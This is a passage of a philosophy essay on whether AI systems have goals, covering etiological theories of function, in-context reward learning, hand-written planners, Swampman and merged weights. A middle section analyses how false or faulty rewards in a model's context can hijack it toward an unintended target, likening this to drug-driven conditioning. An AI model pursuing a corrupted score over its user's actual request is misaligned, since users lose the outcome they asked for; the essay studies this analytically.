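The other two rules are more promising for Garson, whose theory requires a population in which some members outlast others because of their effects. Roloff thinks the population is the hardest part to establish when the selection happens within an individual. The recorded episodes form a population of sorts, but they all stay in the record, so none outlasts the others. Kwon and colleagues note that some designers filter an agent's memory by reward. An episode that survives the filter because it earned reward meets Garson's conditions, much as a useful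 note does, but the function would belong to the stored episode, not yet to the model.

The tendencies to choose red, green and blue are another candidate. Under the reinforcement rule, the tendency to choose blue grows and the others shrink because choosing blue was rewarded. But these tendencies are three numbers that the model recalculates each time it acts, whereas the neurons in Garson's example are separate things that survive or die. The case would be stronger if researchers found separate patterns in the activations that competed for influence and lasted between episodes. Fang's stored computations do last, but nobody has shown that they compete.

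Garson could reply that an infant who learns to cry piercingly has no population of cries either, only tendencies that strengthen or weaken depending on their results. This reply is reasonable for reinforcement but fits inference less well. On Roloff's reading, a thing acquires a function of Garson's kind only after several rounds of selection, whereas under the inference rule the model is certain about blue after one reward and the second visit changes nothing.

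On Nicholas Shea's theory, as Williams summarises it, an outcome counts as a success for a system if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition behind the behaviour. The theory doesn't require a population. Williams applies it to the training of language models, but it also seems to cover learning within the context window. Earlier rewards for reaching blue helped to create the model's present disposition to go there, whether by reinforcement or by inference.

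The rewards change the disposition of the whole system, which for the model includes the record. If someone deletes the record, the system loses that disposition. A critic could object that the rewards haven't created any disposition, because a model with fixed weights was always disposed to go to blue given a record like this one. But the same objection would apply to the infant, who was always disposed to develop a piercing cry given a father who responded to it.

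The origin of the record causes more difficulty for Shea's theory. If an engineer invented the four episodes and pasted them into the context, the model would go to blue exactly as before, but its own visits to blue squares would have played no part in this. The rewards would be information about blue squares rather than feedback on the model's behaviour, so the disposition wouldn't get a function from learning by feedback. Two models with the same weights and context could then differ in whether the context had given them a new function. Butlin accepts a similar difference between a trained game player and its copy, but the difference is odder here because it depends only on whether four lines of text are true. An etiological theorist can make the result less odd by pointing out that both models may still have a derived purpose from training.

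### Labels, single choices and sequences

To have a goal in Butlin's sense, a system must have a function in Shea's sense and also be sensitive to what its outputs make possible later. A context full of labelled examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, provides no information about this. Even if the forward pass carried out gradient descent on these examples, it would at most give the model a function, as training on labelled pictures of pandas did for AlexNet.

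Bandit problems are a harder case. Butlin doesn't count bandit solvers as agents in general, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. If an in-context learner makes one choice per episode and the grid then resets, its choice doesn't change the next grid either. But the choice does change the model's next input, because the choice and the reward go into the record. Trying an unfamiliar colour may earn nothing now but lead to better choices later.

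Butlin's formal conditions refer to inputs rather than the state of the environment, so a model could meet them on a bandit problem if training had rewarded it over whole series of choices. Such a model would explore because exploring had led to more reward later. A simple program that keeps an average reward for each option and usually picks the highest would still fail the conditions, because it doesn't account for how a choice will affect the information it has later. This slightly extends Butlin's view, but it seems to follow from his definition.

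When an episode has several steps, the model can learn that one move makes another possible. In Laskin and colleagues' Dark Key-to-Door environment, the agent must find an invisible key before it can open an invisible door. In their version, finding the key earns a reward of 1, so an agent could seek it without any regard to the door. If only opening the door were rewarded, a model that learned from the record to fetch the key first would do so because of what the key led to.

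Relying on inference would not prevent a model from being an agent. Butlin counts as agents systems that use R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each situation, and chooses actions by looking several steps ahead. A model that extracted the same information from its record and planned with it would be learning in a way that is sensitive to later consequences. To count as an agent, it would also have to do this because the process served to promote reward. Training by a method like ORBIT can establish that, but the context alone can't.

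### Rewards that pull against training

Rewards in the context may favour something other than what the model was trained to do or what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an instruction-trained model to go to blue, but a faulty scoring program gives a reward of 1 for each visit to red. After several episodes, the model goes to red. Garson and Papineau disagree with Roloff about a similar case in animals.

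Animals learn from the consequences of their behaviour partly through dopamine. When an outcome is better than expected, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections between neurons that produced the behaviour. Alcohol, nicotine and amphetamines cause large releases of dopamine whether or not anything good has happened, so the same mechanism strengthens whatever behaviour led to the drug.

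Roloff reports that Garson and Papineau treat the hijacked mechanism as a selection process in its own right. The mechanism retains neural structures because they lead to the drug, so those structures acquire the new function of making the animal seek the drug. Garson and Papineau deny that this function derives from the ordinary function of conditioning, because the dopamine release didn't come about in the way that made conditioning useful to the animal's ancestors.

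Roloff replies that the habit does have a derived function, because the dopamine strengthens the connections in the usual way and only the cause of its release is unusual. This is close enough to the Normal explanation to count, just as a belief formed in bad light still counts as a belief. Roloff leaves open whether the habit also has a function of the kind Garson and Papineau describe.

The two views suggest different standards for the same habit. If the habit's function is to get the drug, it succeeds whenever the animal gets some. If the habit inherits its function from conditioning, that function is presumably to bring the animal some real benefit, and the habit may fail at this even if the animal gets the drug every time.

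The faulty score is like the drug. Scores normally help a model complete its task, and the model is responding to this one in the usual way, but the score no longer depends on whether the model has done what the user asked. On Roloff's view, the tendency to go to red has the derived function of carrying out the user's request and is failing to perform it. On Garson and Papineau's view, the tendency might have the new function of reaching red, if the learning in the context meets Garson's conditions. These verdicts are compatible, because one tendency can have two functions. The new function would be much less durable than an addict's, because the model's tendency ends when someone clears the context, whereas a drug habit remains in the brain after the drug has worn off.

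Roloff's verdict also depends on how training used the scores. ORBIT rewarded the model for completing games, so the feedback in its context was useful as evidence of how to complete them, and a faulty score would be misleading evidence. Other methods show the model the same reward that training is increasing. The training history then fits "use the score to find out what the task requires" and "raise the score" equally well, and a model that goes to red may be doing what it was trained to do.

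A network can respond to rewards that go against a trained habit without being hijacked. Laskin and colleagues tested algorithm distillation on a bandit with ten options. The reward was more likely to be under odd-numbered options 95% of the time in training, and under even-numbered options 95% of the time in the test. The network handled the reversal better than RL², an earlier method that trains a network by reinforcement learning across many episodes. A network that switches to even numbers is going against what was usually rewarded in training, but it is still doing what the source algorithm would do with those rewards. A chameleon does something similar when it turns brown on a brown wall, although most of its ancestors sat on leaves.

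Models that haven't been trained to learn from rewards in their context appear hard to hijack with rewards. When Kwon and colleagues labelled the worst of ten programs as the best, Qwen-3.5-9B repeated it 3.0% of the time instead of 2.5%. The researchers caution that they haven't fully explored cases where rewards conflict with what a model already prefers. Training a model to learn from rewards in its context would probably make it easier to hijack, because a false reward can mislead a model only to the extent that the model responds to rewards.

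## Does a hand-written planner have goals, and where do they come from?

The planner on the coloured grid never receives rewards, so they can't mislead it. It has no weights and no record of earlier episodes, and it works out its route to the blue square from scratch each time it runs. If it has a goal, that goal can't come from anything it has learned.

### How a planner finds blue

A planner works with a set of states and a set of actions. On the grid, a state is the square the robot is on, and the actions are moves right, down, left and up. The program also needs a map, T(s, a), which gives the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. Finally, it needs a goal test, G(s), which is true or false of each state. Given a starting state, the program searches for the shortest sequence of actions that ends in a state where G is true.

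Suppose the grid is three by three, with squares numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom. The robot starts on square 1, square 6 is blue, square 8 is red, and a wall fills square 5. One standard method, breadth-first search, keeps a queue of squares and a route to each. It takes the first square from the queue and applies the goal test. If the test is false, it adds the square's open neighbours to the end of the queue, trying right, down, left and up in that order and skipping any it has queued before. The search goes as follows, with R for a move right and D for a move down.

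| Square tested | Is it blue? | Squares added, with routes | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 (R), 4 (D) | 2, 4 |
| 2 | No | 3 (RR) | 4, 3 |
| 4 | No | 7 (DD) | 3, 7 |
| 3 | No | 6 (RRD) | 7, 6 |
| 7 | No | 8 (DDR) | 6, 8 |
| 6 | Yes | None | Search ends |

The program returns the plan "right, right, down". The search tests every square two moves away before any three moves away, so it would have found a shorter route to blue if one existed.

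If we change the goal test to "is this square red?" and leave everything else alone, the search tests the same squares in the same order, but it rejects square 6, adds square 9 to the queue, and stops at square 8. The plan is now "down, down, right", which differs from the first plan at every move. The program contains no instruction to go right from square 1. In the first plan, the robot went right only because that led to blue on the map. If the test is "is this square purple?", the program tests all eight open squares and reports that there is no route.

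Programs like this are much older than modern machine learning. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planner for a robot called Shakey that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. STRIPS described each action by the conditions it required and the facts it would make true or false. People gave it a goal by stating facts that should be true at the end, such as a certain box being in a certain room.

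### Must an agent have learned?

Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought. As Butlin explains, this means that what a thought is about must affect what the system does. Dretske therefore required the system to have learned its response partly because of what its internal state correlates with.

The planner's map entry for square 6 correlates with a blue square, but the planner didn't learn to send the robot there. A programmer connected the entry to the robot's movements by writing the test and the search. She did so because the entry correlates with blue, so the correlation still helps explain the connection, though through her knowledge rather than the planner's experience. Dennett made a similar objection to Dretske in 1991. According to Butlin, Dennett asked why learning had to establish the connection when evolution or design could do so too.

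Butlin considers two replies but grants that a full defence would need more. One is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would be agents. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that correlates with the season. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying, and it doesn't help exclude the planner. Neither the thermostat's response nor the plant's depends on what that response will make possible later, so Butlin's requirement of sensitivity to instrumental value already excludes both. The learning requirement is needed only to exclude systems that choose means to an end without having learned to, and the dispute is about whether to exclude those systems.

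Butlin gives one example of such a system, a robot programmed to move efficiently through a specific maze. Its moves are instrumental although it has learned nothing, and few people would call it an agent. But the programmer found the route, and the robot only repeats it. If somebody fills square 3 with a second wall, a robot that can only repeat "right, right, down" will drive into it. Once the planner's map includes the new wall, the planner instead returns "down, down, right, right, up".

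Butlin's other reply is that agents must be autonomous, meaning partly independent of what their designers knew or of the information that went into their initial form. He thinks planners have little autonomy. This is fair when the programmer typed in the map, since every route then follows from what she typed. But people often don't know what follows from what they know. For example, a programmer may lose every game to a chess program she wrote. If a camera supplies the map, the route also depends on information the programmer never had. The planner still hasn't learned, in the sense of changing how it responds to a given map, but it depends less on its designer.

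Another part of Butlin's paper gives Dennett some support. Butlin points out that every real form of learning has a function because it came from natural selection or from designers, and he takes this as a reason to be confident that learning can create standards of success. If design can give a learning rule the function of increasing reward, it can presumably give a search routine the function of finding routes to blue.

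Butlin's wording also leaves room for planners. His formal definition requires "a process which includes learning", but in his conclusion he says that an agent's dispositions must arise from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value. Search is a simple kind of reasoning, although Butlin may have in mind only reasoning with a model that the system has learned. He considers basing agency on reasoning in the moment, but objects that this wouldn't distinguish AlexNet from DQN, because neither reasons much before it responds. His objection shows that an agent need not reason, but reasoning could still be enough for agency in some cases. One could count DQN as an agent because of how it learned and the planner because of how it reasons.

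### Who owns the mechanism?

Räz (2016) argues more directly for the learning requirement in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. He holds that an agent must control what it does, that control requires it to own the mechanism behind its behaviour, and that a system comes to own such a mechanism by learning.

Räz's main example is a simple learning program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves in that direction, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program moves left or right with equal probability, whichever arrow it sees. Each successful block strengthens the link between that arrow and that move. In the early rounds, the designers' choices and a random number generator account for everything the program does, so Räz doesn't count its moves as actions. Later the strengths of the links depend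 on what has worked for the program, and he is willing to treat them as very rudimentary reasons of its own.

Räz contrasts this learner with a program whose designers have fixed the right response to each arrow in advance. It plays perfectly from the first round, but he denies it even rudimentary agency because the designers have completely determined its behaviour. The same reasoning might seem to rule out agency in the planner. In another version of the game, however, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds, and the fixed program would then make the wrong move every time. The learner can recover, and it does so faster if its old links fade over time, although fading also lowers the best success rate it can reach.

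A planner would behave differently from either. It would choose the right move immediately, without practice, once someone corrected its model of the game. Until then, it would keep making the wrong move, because it can't correct the model from its own failures. Räz therefore has a fair point about control, since a system that can't detect errors in its model depends on someone else to keep the model accurate.

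But it is less clear that a mechanism written by designers can't belong to the system. Räz admits that designers also chose the learner's structure and learning rule, and that the outcome of its learning is predictable. He could reply that only the learned links belong to the learner. But no designer chose the planner's route to blue either, since the program worked it out from its information. If predictable links can belong to a learner, we need a further reason why a predictable route can't belong to a planner.

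### A planner that learns its map

R-Max, the algorithm that records what each action leads to and the reward in each state, is useful here because it combines learning with planning. Suppose it explores the grid and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches blue. Its table ends up matching the map the programmer typed into the planner. R-Max then calculates the total reward of every sequence of moves up to a fixed length. If it looks only two moves ahead, it can't choose between right and down because neither leads to blue that soon, but if it looks three moves ahead, it finds "right, right, down".

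Butlin counts R-Max as an agent but not the planner. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that reinforcement learning systems which search forward through a model are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. A learner that searches ahead can therefore have a more sophisticated kind of agency, while a system that searches ahead without learning doesn't have even the minimal kind. These claims are consistent, but they make a great deal depend on whether the system or its programmer filled in the tables.

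The difficulty is clearer if the system learns only part of its map. Suppose the programmer forgot the wall in square 5, and the robot adds it to the map after bumping into it. The planner's route to red then changes from "right, down, down", which goes straight into the wall, to "down, down, right". Its route to blue was already "right, right, down", and the correction doesn't change it. On Butlin's view, the trip to red counts as an action because learning helps to explain it. The trip to blue apparently doesn't, though the same program planned both trips from the same map.

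Butlin could reply that the robot's experience still helps to explain its trip to blue, because the robot would have gone another way if it had bumped into something on square 3. But that makes agency depend partly on what the system could have learned, and Butlin says he prefers to judge by the causes of what it actually does. He also says systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of their outputs. The planner with one learned wall would then be an agent to a very small degree. This is a reasonable view of a borderline case, but it makes the line between planners and agents less important.

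The robot is looking for blue because of the programmer's test, not because of what it learned about the wall, which only helped it get around the grid. R-Max does learn which squares give reward, but an engineer decided that blue would give reward, and engineers chose the game score as DQN's reward. If a planner's goal can't be its own because a person chose it, the same should be true of R-Max and DQN. An opponent who wants to exclude only the planner has to appeal to how the planner got its ability to reach the goal, not to who set the goal.

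### Purposes from designers and users

An etiological theorist who wants to say that planners have goals can look for a history outside the program. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several rival views of what gives artefacts their functions: designers' intentions, users' goals and practices, the part an artefact plays in a larger system (as a spam filter does in an email system), or its history of selection and use.

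The planner's search routine has a selection history even though it was never trained. Programmers have copied breadth-first search from one program to another for decades because it finds shortest routes, so finding such routes is a proper function of the routine on Millikan's definition. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that screwdrivers likewise have the direct function of turning screws because people keep making them for that purpose. The user's intention also gives a particular screwdriver the derived function of driving a particular screw into a particular piece of wood.

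In the same way, the search routine has the direct function of finding the shortest route to a state that passes whatever test it receives. This function is relational, and its adaptor on this run is the test "is this square blue?" The account of the chameleon therefore applies to the planner quite well, so long as somebody copied the search routine from earlier programs that worked. A program that uses a completely new method has no such ancestors, so the only obvious source of its purpose is its author's intention.

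A programmer's intention fits the broad idea behind etiological accounts, because it comes before the program and explains why the program exists. But selected-effects functions require that earlier things actually had the effect, while an intention requires only that somebody hopes for it. For example, inventors have built many machines that were supposed to run forever. Their intentions explain what the machines were for, but none of the machines has worked, so no past success explains why anyone built them.

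Millikan's derived functions connect intentions with selection. If a new intention inherits its function from the mechanisms that form intentions, a tool made to carry out that intention can inherit the function too. The planner's purpose then depends on a real history of success, though the history is of human intentions rather than of planners. Any doubt about Millikan's step from old intentions to new ones is therefore also a doubt about the planner's purpose.

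### Functions from deployment

One could instead let intentions create functions directly, without asking what evolution selected those intentions for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes this for AI systems. It is mainly about what the internal states of such systems represent, but its definitions apply to functions in general. A system has the "deployment function" of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. The planner has the deployment function of reaching blue once somebody uses it for that.

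The parts of a system get their functions from the whole. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. In the planner, the goal test's function is to pick out blue squares, and the queue's function is to keep nearer squares ahead of more distant ones. The programmer had both functions in mind when she wrote these components.

Nobody has detailed intentions for the parts of a trained network. According to the proposal, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The proposal's counterexample is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they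 wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals helped it last. On the proposal's view, forming these structures was therefore a function of the minerals, and a network's components can have functions in the same way.

This is a good reply to the claim that designers must understand a component before their intentions can give it a function, but a weak argument against etiological accounts. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the plate-like structures also help explain why the recipe persisted, so forming them could be a selected function of the minerals. The two accounts disagree only about the first walls built with the recipe, whose minerals had a deployment function but no selected one.

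The definition also has trouble with components that have never worked. Suppose a circuit in a network would help a robot find blue if it carried information about colour, but a fault has always stopped it from doing so. The circuit contributes nothing to the deployment function, so by the definition it has no function and can't be malfunctioning. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* says that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", but applying this requires a way to tell what contribution is characteristic of a circuit that has always been faulty. One can ask the planner's programmer what a faulty line was meant to do, but there is no equivalent for a network, so Hurshman's objection keeps some force here.

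Its author claims that deployment functions are better suited than etiological functions to what interpretability researchers (who study the insides of AI models) want to explain. They usually want to know how a component helps with the task people use the system for now, even if training favoured the component for something else. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but less so when researchers worry that a system is working against its users, because what training favoured may then be a better guide to what the system will do.

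### The planner's goal or the user's?

A can opener has a deployment function, but it doesn't have the goal of opening cans. If the same is true of the planner, "reach blue" is only the user's goal, and the planner is a tool for achieving it.

One difference between the planner and a can opener is that the planner makes moves because of what they would lead to. It sends the robot right from square 1 because, on its map, going right leads to blue. Butlin explains an agent's outputs in a similar way, by their contribution to reward over an episode. The main difference is that DQN's moves depend on what similar moves led to in the past, while the planner's depend on what the program calculates they will lead to. History can explain why reaching blue counts as success for the planner, but the search explains why it makes one move rather than another.

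The planner's target can also differ from the user's. Suppose she sends the robot to the blue square because its charger is there, and then somebody moves the charger to the red square. The robot still goes to blue. Or suppose she changes her mind after the robot sets off but forgets to stop it. Nobody now wants the robot to reach blue, but it keeps going, and if the program updates its map and replans after each move, it will find a way around new obstacles. In neither case could an onlooker predict the robot's route from what the user wants now. It makes more sense to say that the planner has a goal it got from her, which anyone can read in the program's goal test.

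A goal can be the planner's even if someone else supplied it, since people often give each other goals. But an employee who has agreed to deliver a parcel can weigh this against other things she cares about, and may refuse if the address looks dangerous. The planner has nothing to weigh against reaching blue. If someone changes the goal test to red, it will search for red just as thoroughly. So the planner can have a goal in the sense that explains its choice of moves, without having any concerns of its own that would give it a reason to accept or keep that goal.

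### Goals that no designer foresaw

A user can also give the planner a test that its designer never thought of, such as "is this the square farthest from the start?" On the grid this is square 9, and the plan is "right, right, down, down". The designer had no intention about square 9, but she intended the program to work with any test the user entered, so the user's test is an adaptor like any other. This case is easier than that of the word "turquoise", where it was unclear how general a rule training had selected. Here the designer wrote the general rule into the search routine, which applies whatever test it receives to each square in turn.

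It is harder to say what the planner is for when its user has a goal that the designers would have rejected. Suppose a company writes a planner for moving parcels around a warehouse, and a thief uses it to find a way past the guards. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), artefacts can serve purposes that their makers never intended because people impose ends on them from outside. On the deployment account, the thief's use is enough to give the planner the function of avoiding guards. If the route then leads him straight to a guard, the planner has failed at what he was using it for, but not at anything the company designed it to do. Whether it has malfunctioned depends on whether we mean the thief's purpose or the company's.

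The two etiological ways of including planners can give different answers about the same run. Suppose the user wants blue but types "red" by mistake. If the planner's purpose comes from her intention, its purpose is to reach blue, and the run fails. If its purpose comes from the history of the search routine, the routine is for finding whatever passes the test it receives. Its purpose on this run is then to find red, and it succeeds. The second answer fits what the program does, while the first explains why the user can complain about the result. If a hardware fault had changed the test to red instead, the search routine would have the same history, so its purpose would still be to find red, although nobody had asked for red. A planner that came about by accident would have neither kind of history.

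## Can a system with no history at all have goals?

Suppose a faulty memory chip fills with random ones and zeros that happen to encode the planner from the coloured grid, including its map and its test for whether a square is blue. Somebody connects the robot, and it goes right, right and down to the blue square. If a camera adds a new wall to the map, the program finds another route. It does everything the hand-written planner does, but no programmer, user or training run explains why it exists.

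Philosophers have discussed a human version of this case since 1987, when Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the two apart. In the passage that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds* (1996), Davidson insists that they still differ. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and he means nothing by the sounds he makes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson raised the case as a possible problem for his own theory of thought, which depended on history but not on functions.

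Applied to goals, the argument against etiological accounts runs as follows.

1. On an etiological account, nothing has a goal unless it has a suitable history of selection, learning or design.
2. Swampman has no such history.
3. So, on an etiological account, Swampman has no goals.
4. But Swampman does have goals. When he opens the fridge, he is trying to get food.
5. So etiological accounts are false.

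The same argument works for the accidental planner, although the claim that it has goals is easier to doubt.

### Accepting that the duplicate has no goals

Butlin thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and Millikan also denies that he has thoughts or purposes. Neander explains that this seems so wrong because people are used to inferring a thing's function from how it looks. The inference works in nature, where anything as intricately organised as an eye comes from selection or design, and fails only in cases that philosophers invent.

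Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, gives a better reason for accepting the verdict. Suppose a clot blocks one of your arteries and you have a heart attack, and at that moment an exact duplicate of you appears by chance. Something is wrong with your heart, because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. But the duplicate has no history that determines what the lump in its chest ought to do. We call it a failing heart only because it resembles human hearts, and we could just as well compare it with the organs of some alien species in which blocked arteries are healthy.

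The planner example supports the same conclusion. If a stray electric charge changes the colour test from blue to red, the hand-written planner has a fault, because its author wanted it to find blue, while the accidental planner has only changed from one chance arrangement to another.

Some researchers in AI alignment still find this reply unsatisfactory. Swampman's heart pumps blood, and they think that anyone who denies that pumping is its function has forgotten why functions were interesting. They want to know what makes an arrangement of matter work towards an end. Evolution explains how such an unlikely arrangement came to exist, which is a different question.

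This complaint is reasonable if the aim is to predict or control a system. To keep the robot away from the blue square, an operator needs to know that the program searches for new routes, not where it came from. But an etiological theorist can give the operator this information, because the same physical and computational descriptions apply to both planners. The theorist denies only that the accidental planner would have failed if the robot never arrived.

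Swampman is a harder case because he may be conscious. If experience depends only on the brain's present state, Swampman has experiences as soon as he exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something red is there, which is already a state about something. And if he burns his hand, it is hard to believe that he doesn't want the pain to stop. Dretske avoids the problem by denying that experience depends only on what is inside the head. Neander and Papineau allow that a being could be conscious without having states that are about anything. Both options are hard to accept, but an etiological theorist needs neither for the accidental planner, since nobody supposes it can feel pain. Our confidence that Swampman has goals may come partly from our confidence that he has feelings.

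### Goals that arrive later

Swampman has no history when he appears, but he soon acquires one. Shea counts contributions to an organism's survival as a source of functions, alongside natural selection and learning. Once Swampman has eaten a few meals, his habit of going to the fridge has helped keep him alive, so on Shea's theory it may have the function of getting him food. A later trip to the fridge would then have a purpose that his first trip lacked, even though the two trips looked the same.

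Learning does not easily explain how Swampman could acquire goals. Butlin requires the learning process to have the function of promoting some kind of feedback, and Swampman's brain has no functions at first. Millikan and Neander therefore think that without ancestors he can never begin to learn, but only to "replica-learn", as Neander puts it. An etiological theorist who accepts Shea's theory could answer that Swampman's ability to change his habits first helps him survive, which gives that ability a function, and that the habits it later produces can then give him goals.

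Lalor thinks contact with the surroundings can do much of this within seconds. Suppose Swampman appears just as his original starts to wave away a fly. Swampman's hand moves too, but he will keep waving only if a fly is also near him. If there is one, he follows it with his eyes and mutters about it, and Lalor claims that the states controlling his behaviour are by then about the fly. Lalor still requires a cause that gives the structures behind such states a function and explains why they remain. It isn't clear that the fly provides one, because the fly explains why Swampman keeps waving, but the effects of his earlier waving do not. The effects of earlier instances were what distinguished a zebra's stripes from a glacier's ridge of rubble.

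Another of Lalor's examples comes closer to selection. An imaginary process moves Swampman from planet to planet, removing him wherever he can't breathe or see, and leaves him on Earth because his lungs and eyes work there. Something similar could easily happen to the accidental planner. If an engineer tries the program on several robots and leaves it on the one it steers to the charger on the blue square, the program is on that robot because of what it does there. It has then acquired a purpose, but only because somebody wanted the robot charged.

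### Does the intuition matter?

One could also grant that Swampman seems to have goals but deny that this counts against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this reply. Millikan and Neander compare thoughts with water. In 1700 it was natural to think there could be water that wasn't H₂O, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so there couldn't be. Likewise, if thoughts turn out to depend on history, a Swampman with thoughts only seems possible. Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says the theory is about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen.

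Millikan and Neander's comparison works only if history explains what we want to understand about goals, as chemical structure explains how water behaves. Biologists sort some things by history, including species and offspring. But a program's code explains what the program does regardless of where the code came from, so a critic could say the hidden nature of the program's goals lies in its code.

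Schulte objects to Papineau's version that if thoughts are possible without a history of selection, then the theory hasn't reduced thoughts to such histories. Other critics argue that cases like Swampman's actually occur. Small accidental policies certainly could. On the three-by-three grid, with a wall in square 5 and blue in square 6, a policy can be a table that gives one of four moves for each square. The robot has to move from seven squares. Six of them have a single best move, and square 4 has two, because both ways round the wall are equally long. If a computer fills in the table at random, the chance that the robot will take a shortest route to blue from every square is

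(1/4)⁶ × 1/2 = 1/8192

An ordinary computer could produce thousands of such tables in a day. But we can easily doubt that a table has goals, since it can't find a way round a new wall. A search program can. Even if one fitted into 100 bytes, though, the chance of producing that particular program at random would be about 1 in 10²⁴¹. The accidental systems we might come across are therefore mostly too simple to be convincing counterexamples.

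An accidental table can also acquire a history very easily. If an engineer generates tables until one works and deletes the rest, the remaining table is there because it led to blue. On Garson's theory, that could be enough to give it a function. An identical table that a computer produced on its first try, and nobody has tested, would have no function.

### Copies, edits and mergers

Engineers routinely make less extreme cases than Swampman, in which a system has a history but not the one its behaviour suggests. The network that learned by imitation to copy a reward-trained player is an example. Butlin considers its history the wrong kind for having goals, because the network's own learning took no account of what its moves led to.

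Under Millikan's definition of a proper function, the network's moves could have the function of reaching blue if the engineers chose to record this player because it reached blue. The copy's dispositions to move would then be reproduced from the player's, and would exist because the player's led to blue. Similarly, when a child learns to tie a knot by imitating a parent, the knot is for holding things together even if the child has never seen one slip. On Butlin's view, the network still wouldn't have the goal of reaching blue, but it would gradually become an agent if the engineers went on to train it with rewards.

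Developers usually train a model on one set of machines and then run copies of it on many others, and the copies themselves have not undergone any training. Butlin says his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms, and that a system's outputs are actions only if "the system has undergone" the right learning. Read strictly, this would mean a model stops being an agent when somebody moves it to another computer. It is more sensible to count the original's training, because each number in the new file has the value that training gave it in the old one, so the training explains the outputs of both. This is even clearer on Millikan's definition, because her standard case of an item with a function is a copy of something that worked.

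An etiological theorist then has to explain why a copy of the weights inherits the player's training history but a system trained to imitate its behaviour does not. The best answer is that copying the file preserves the structure that reward shaped, while training an imitator builds a new structure that may produce the same moves in a different way. The difference is then one of degree. If the engineers also trained the imitator to match the player's internal activations, more of the player's structure would carry over, and it would be harder to deny that the player's training explained the imitator's moves.

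A random number generator could also produce the same weights as a trained network by chance. Even for a network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the probability is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, so this is not a practical concern. But if it happened, etiological accounts would imply that only the trained network had a goal, even though the two files were identical. An engineer who mixed up the files could never tell which one had the goal.

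When someone edits a policy's weights by hand, its parts get their functions from different histories. Suppose an engineer changes a few of the rewarded policy's weights so that it goes to red squares. The weights that recognise colours and find routes keep the functions that training gave them, but the choice of red comes from the engineer, much as a planner's goal test comes from its programmer. Going to red therefore succeeds by the engineer's standard but fails by the standard of the original training. If a hardware fault had made the same change, the original training would provide the only standard, and the policy would be malfunctioning.

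Merged weights are more puzzling, because every part can have a good history when the combination has none. Engineers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights:

w = αw_A + (1 − α)w_B

Suppose two simple policies score each square on a grid by a weighted sum of its blueness and redness, then go to the square with the highest score. Policy A learned to seek blue and policy B learned to seek red. An engineer averages their weights equally and puts the merged policy on a grid that also has a purple square, whose blueness and redness are both 0.8.

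| Policy | Weight on blueness | Weight on redness | Score of blue square | Score of red square | Score of purple square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Merged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The merged policy goes to purple, although neither parent would have gone there and no training run rewarded it. Each weight still has a function inherited from one parent, as a mule's heart is for pumping blood although no mule descends from mules. But neither parent's history can make purple the goal of the whole policy. If the engineer hoped for a policy that would go to blue or red, going to purple is a failure by her standard. If she tries many values of α and keeps the one that takes the robot to purple most often, the merged policy gains its own selection history. An untested merged policy has only its maker's intentions to give it a goal,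 so it is the closest that ordinary engineering comes to Swampman.

### Functions and goals without history

Some philosophers avoid the Swampman problem by giving up the historical account of functions. Nanay's *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2014) keeps the idea that mental states are about things because of their functions, but replaces the etiological notion of function and limits the theory to the states that guide action most directly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, a trait has the function of doing X, roughly, if doing X would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart would therefore have the function of pumping blood from the start, because pumping would help him survive and reproduce. A blocked heart that can't pump has the same function, because pumping would still help.

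This definition is too broad unless we limit which possibilities count. Flying with its ears would probably help a pig escape predators, but its ears are not for flying. Nanay's account is also difficult to apply to software. A planner doesn't survive or reproduce as an animal does, so we would need a substitute for fitness. If the substitute were the planner's chance of being kept and copied, pleasing its users would be one of its functions whether or not it reached blue. If it were success in reaching blue, we would be assuming the goal we were trying to explain.

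In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) adopts a theory that defines functions in terms of goals. On this theory, something performs a function when it contributes causally to a goal of the system it belongs to. Christopher Boorse, who gave the theory one of its fullest statements, uses the example of sea turtles, which dig holes for their eggs with their flippers. Selection may never have favoured flippers for digging, but digging helps the turtles to reproduce, so it can be a function of the flippers. A pocketbook can likewise perform the function of stopping a bullet, even if it does so only once and by luck.

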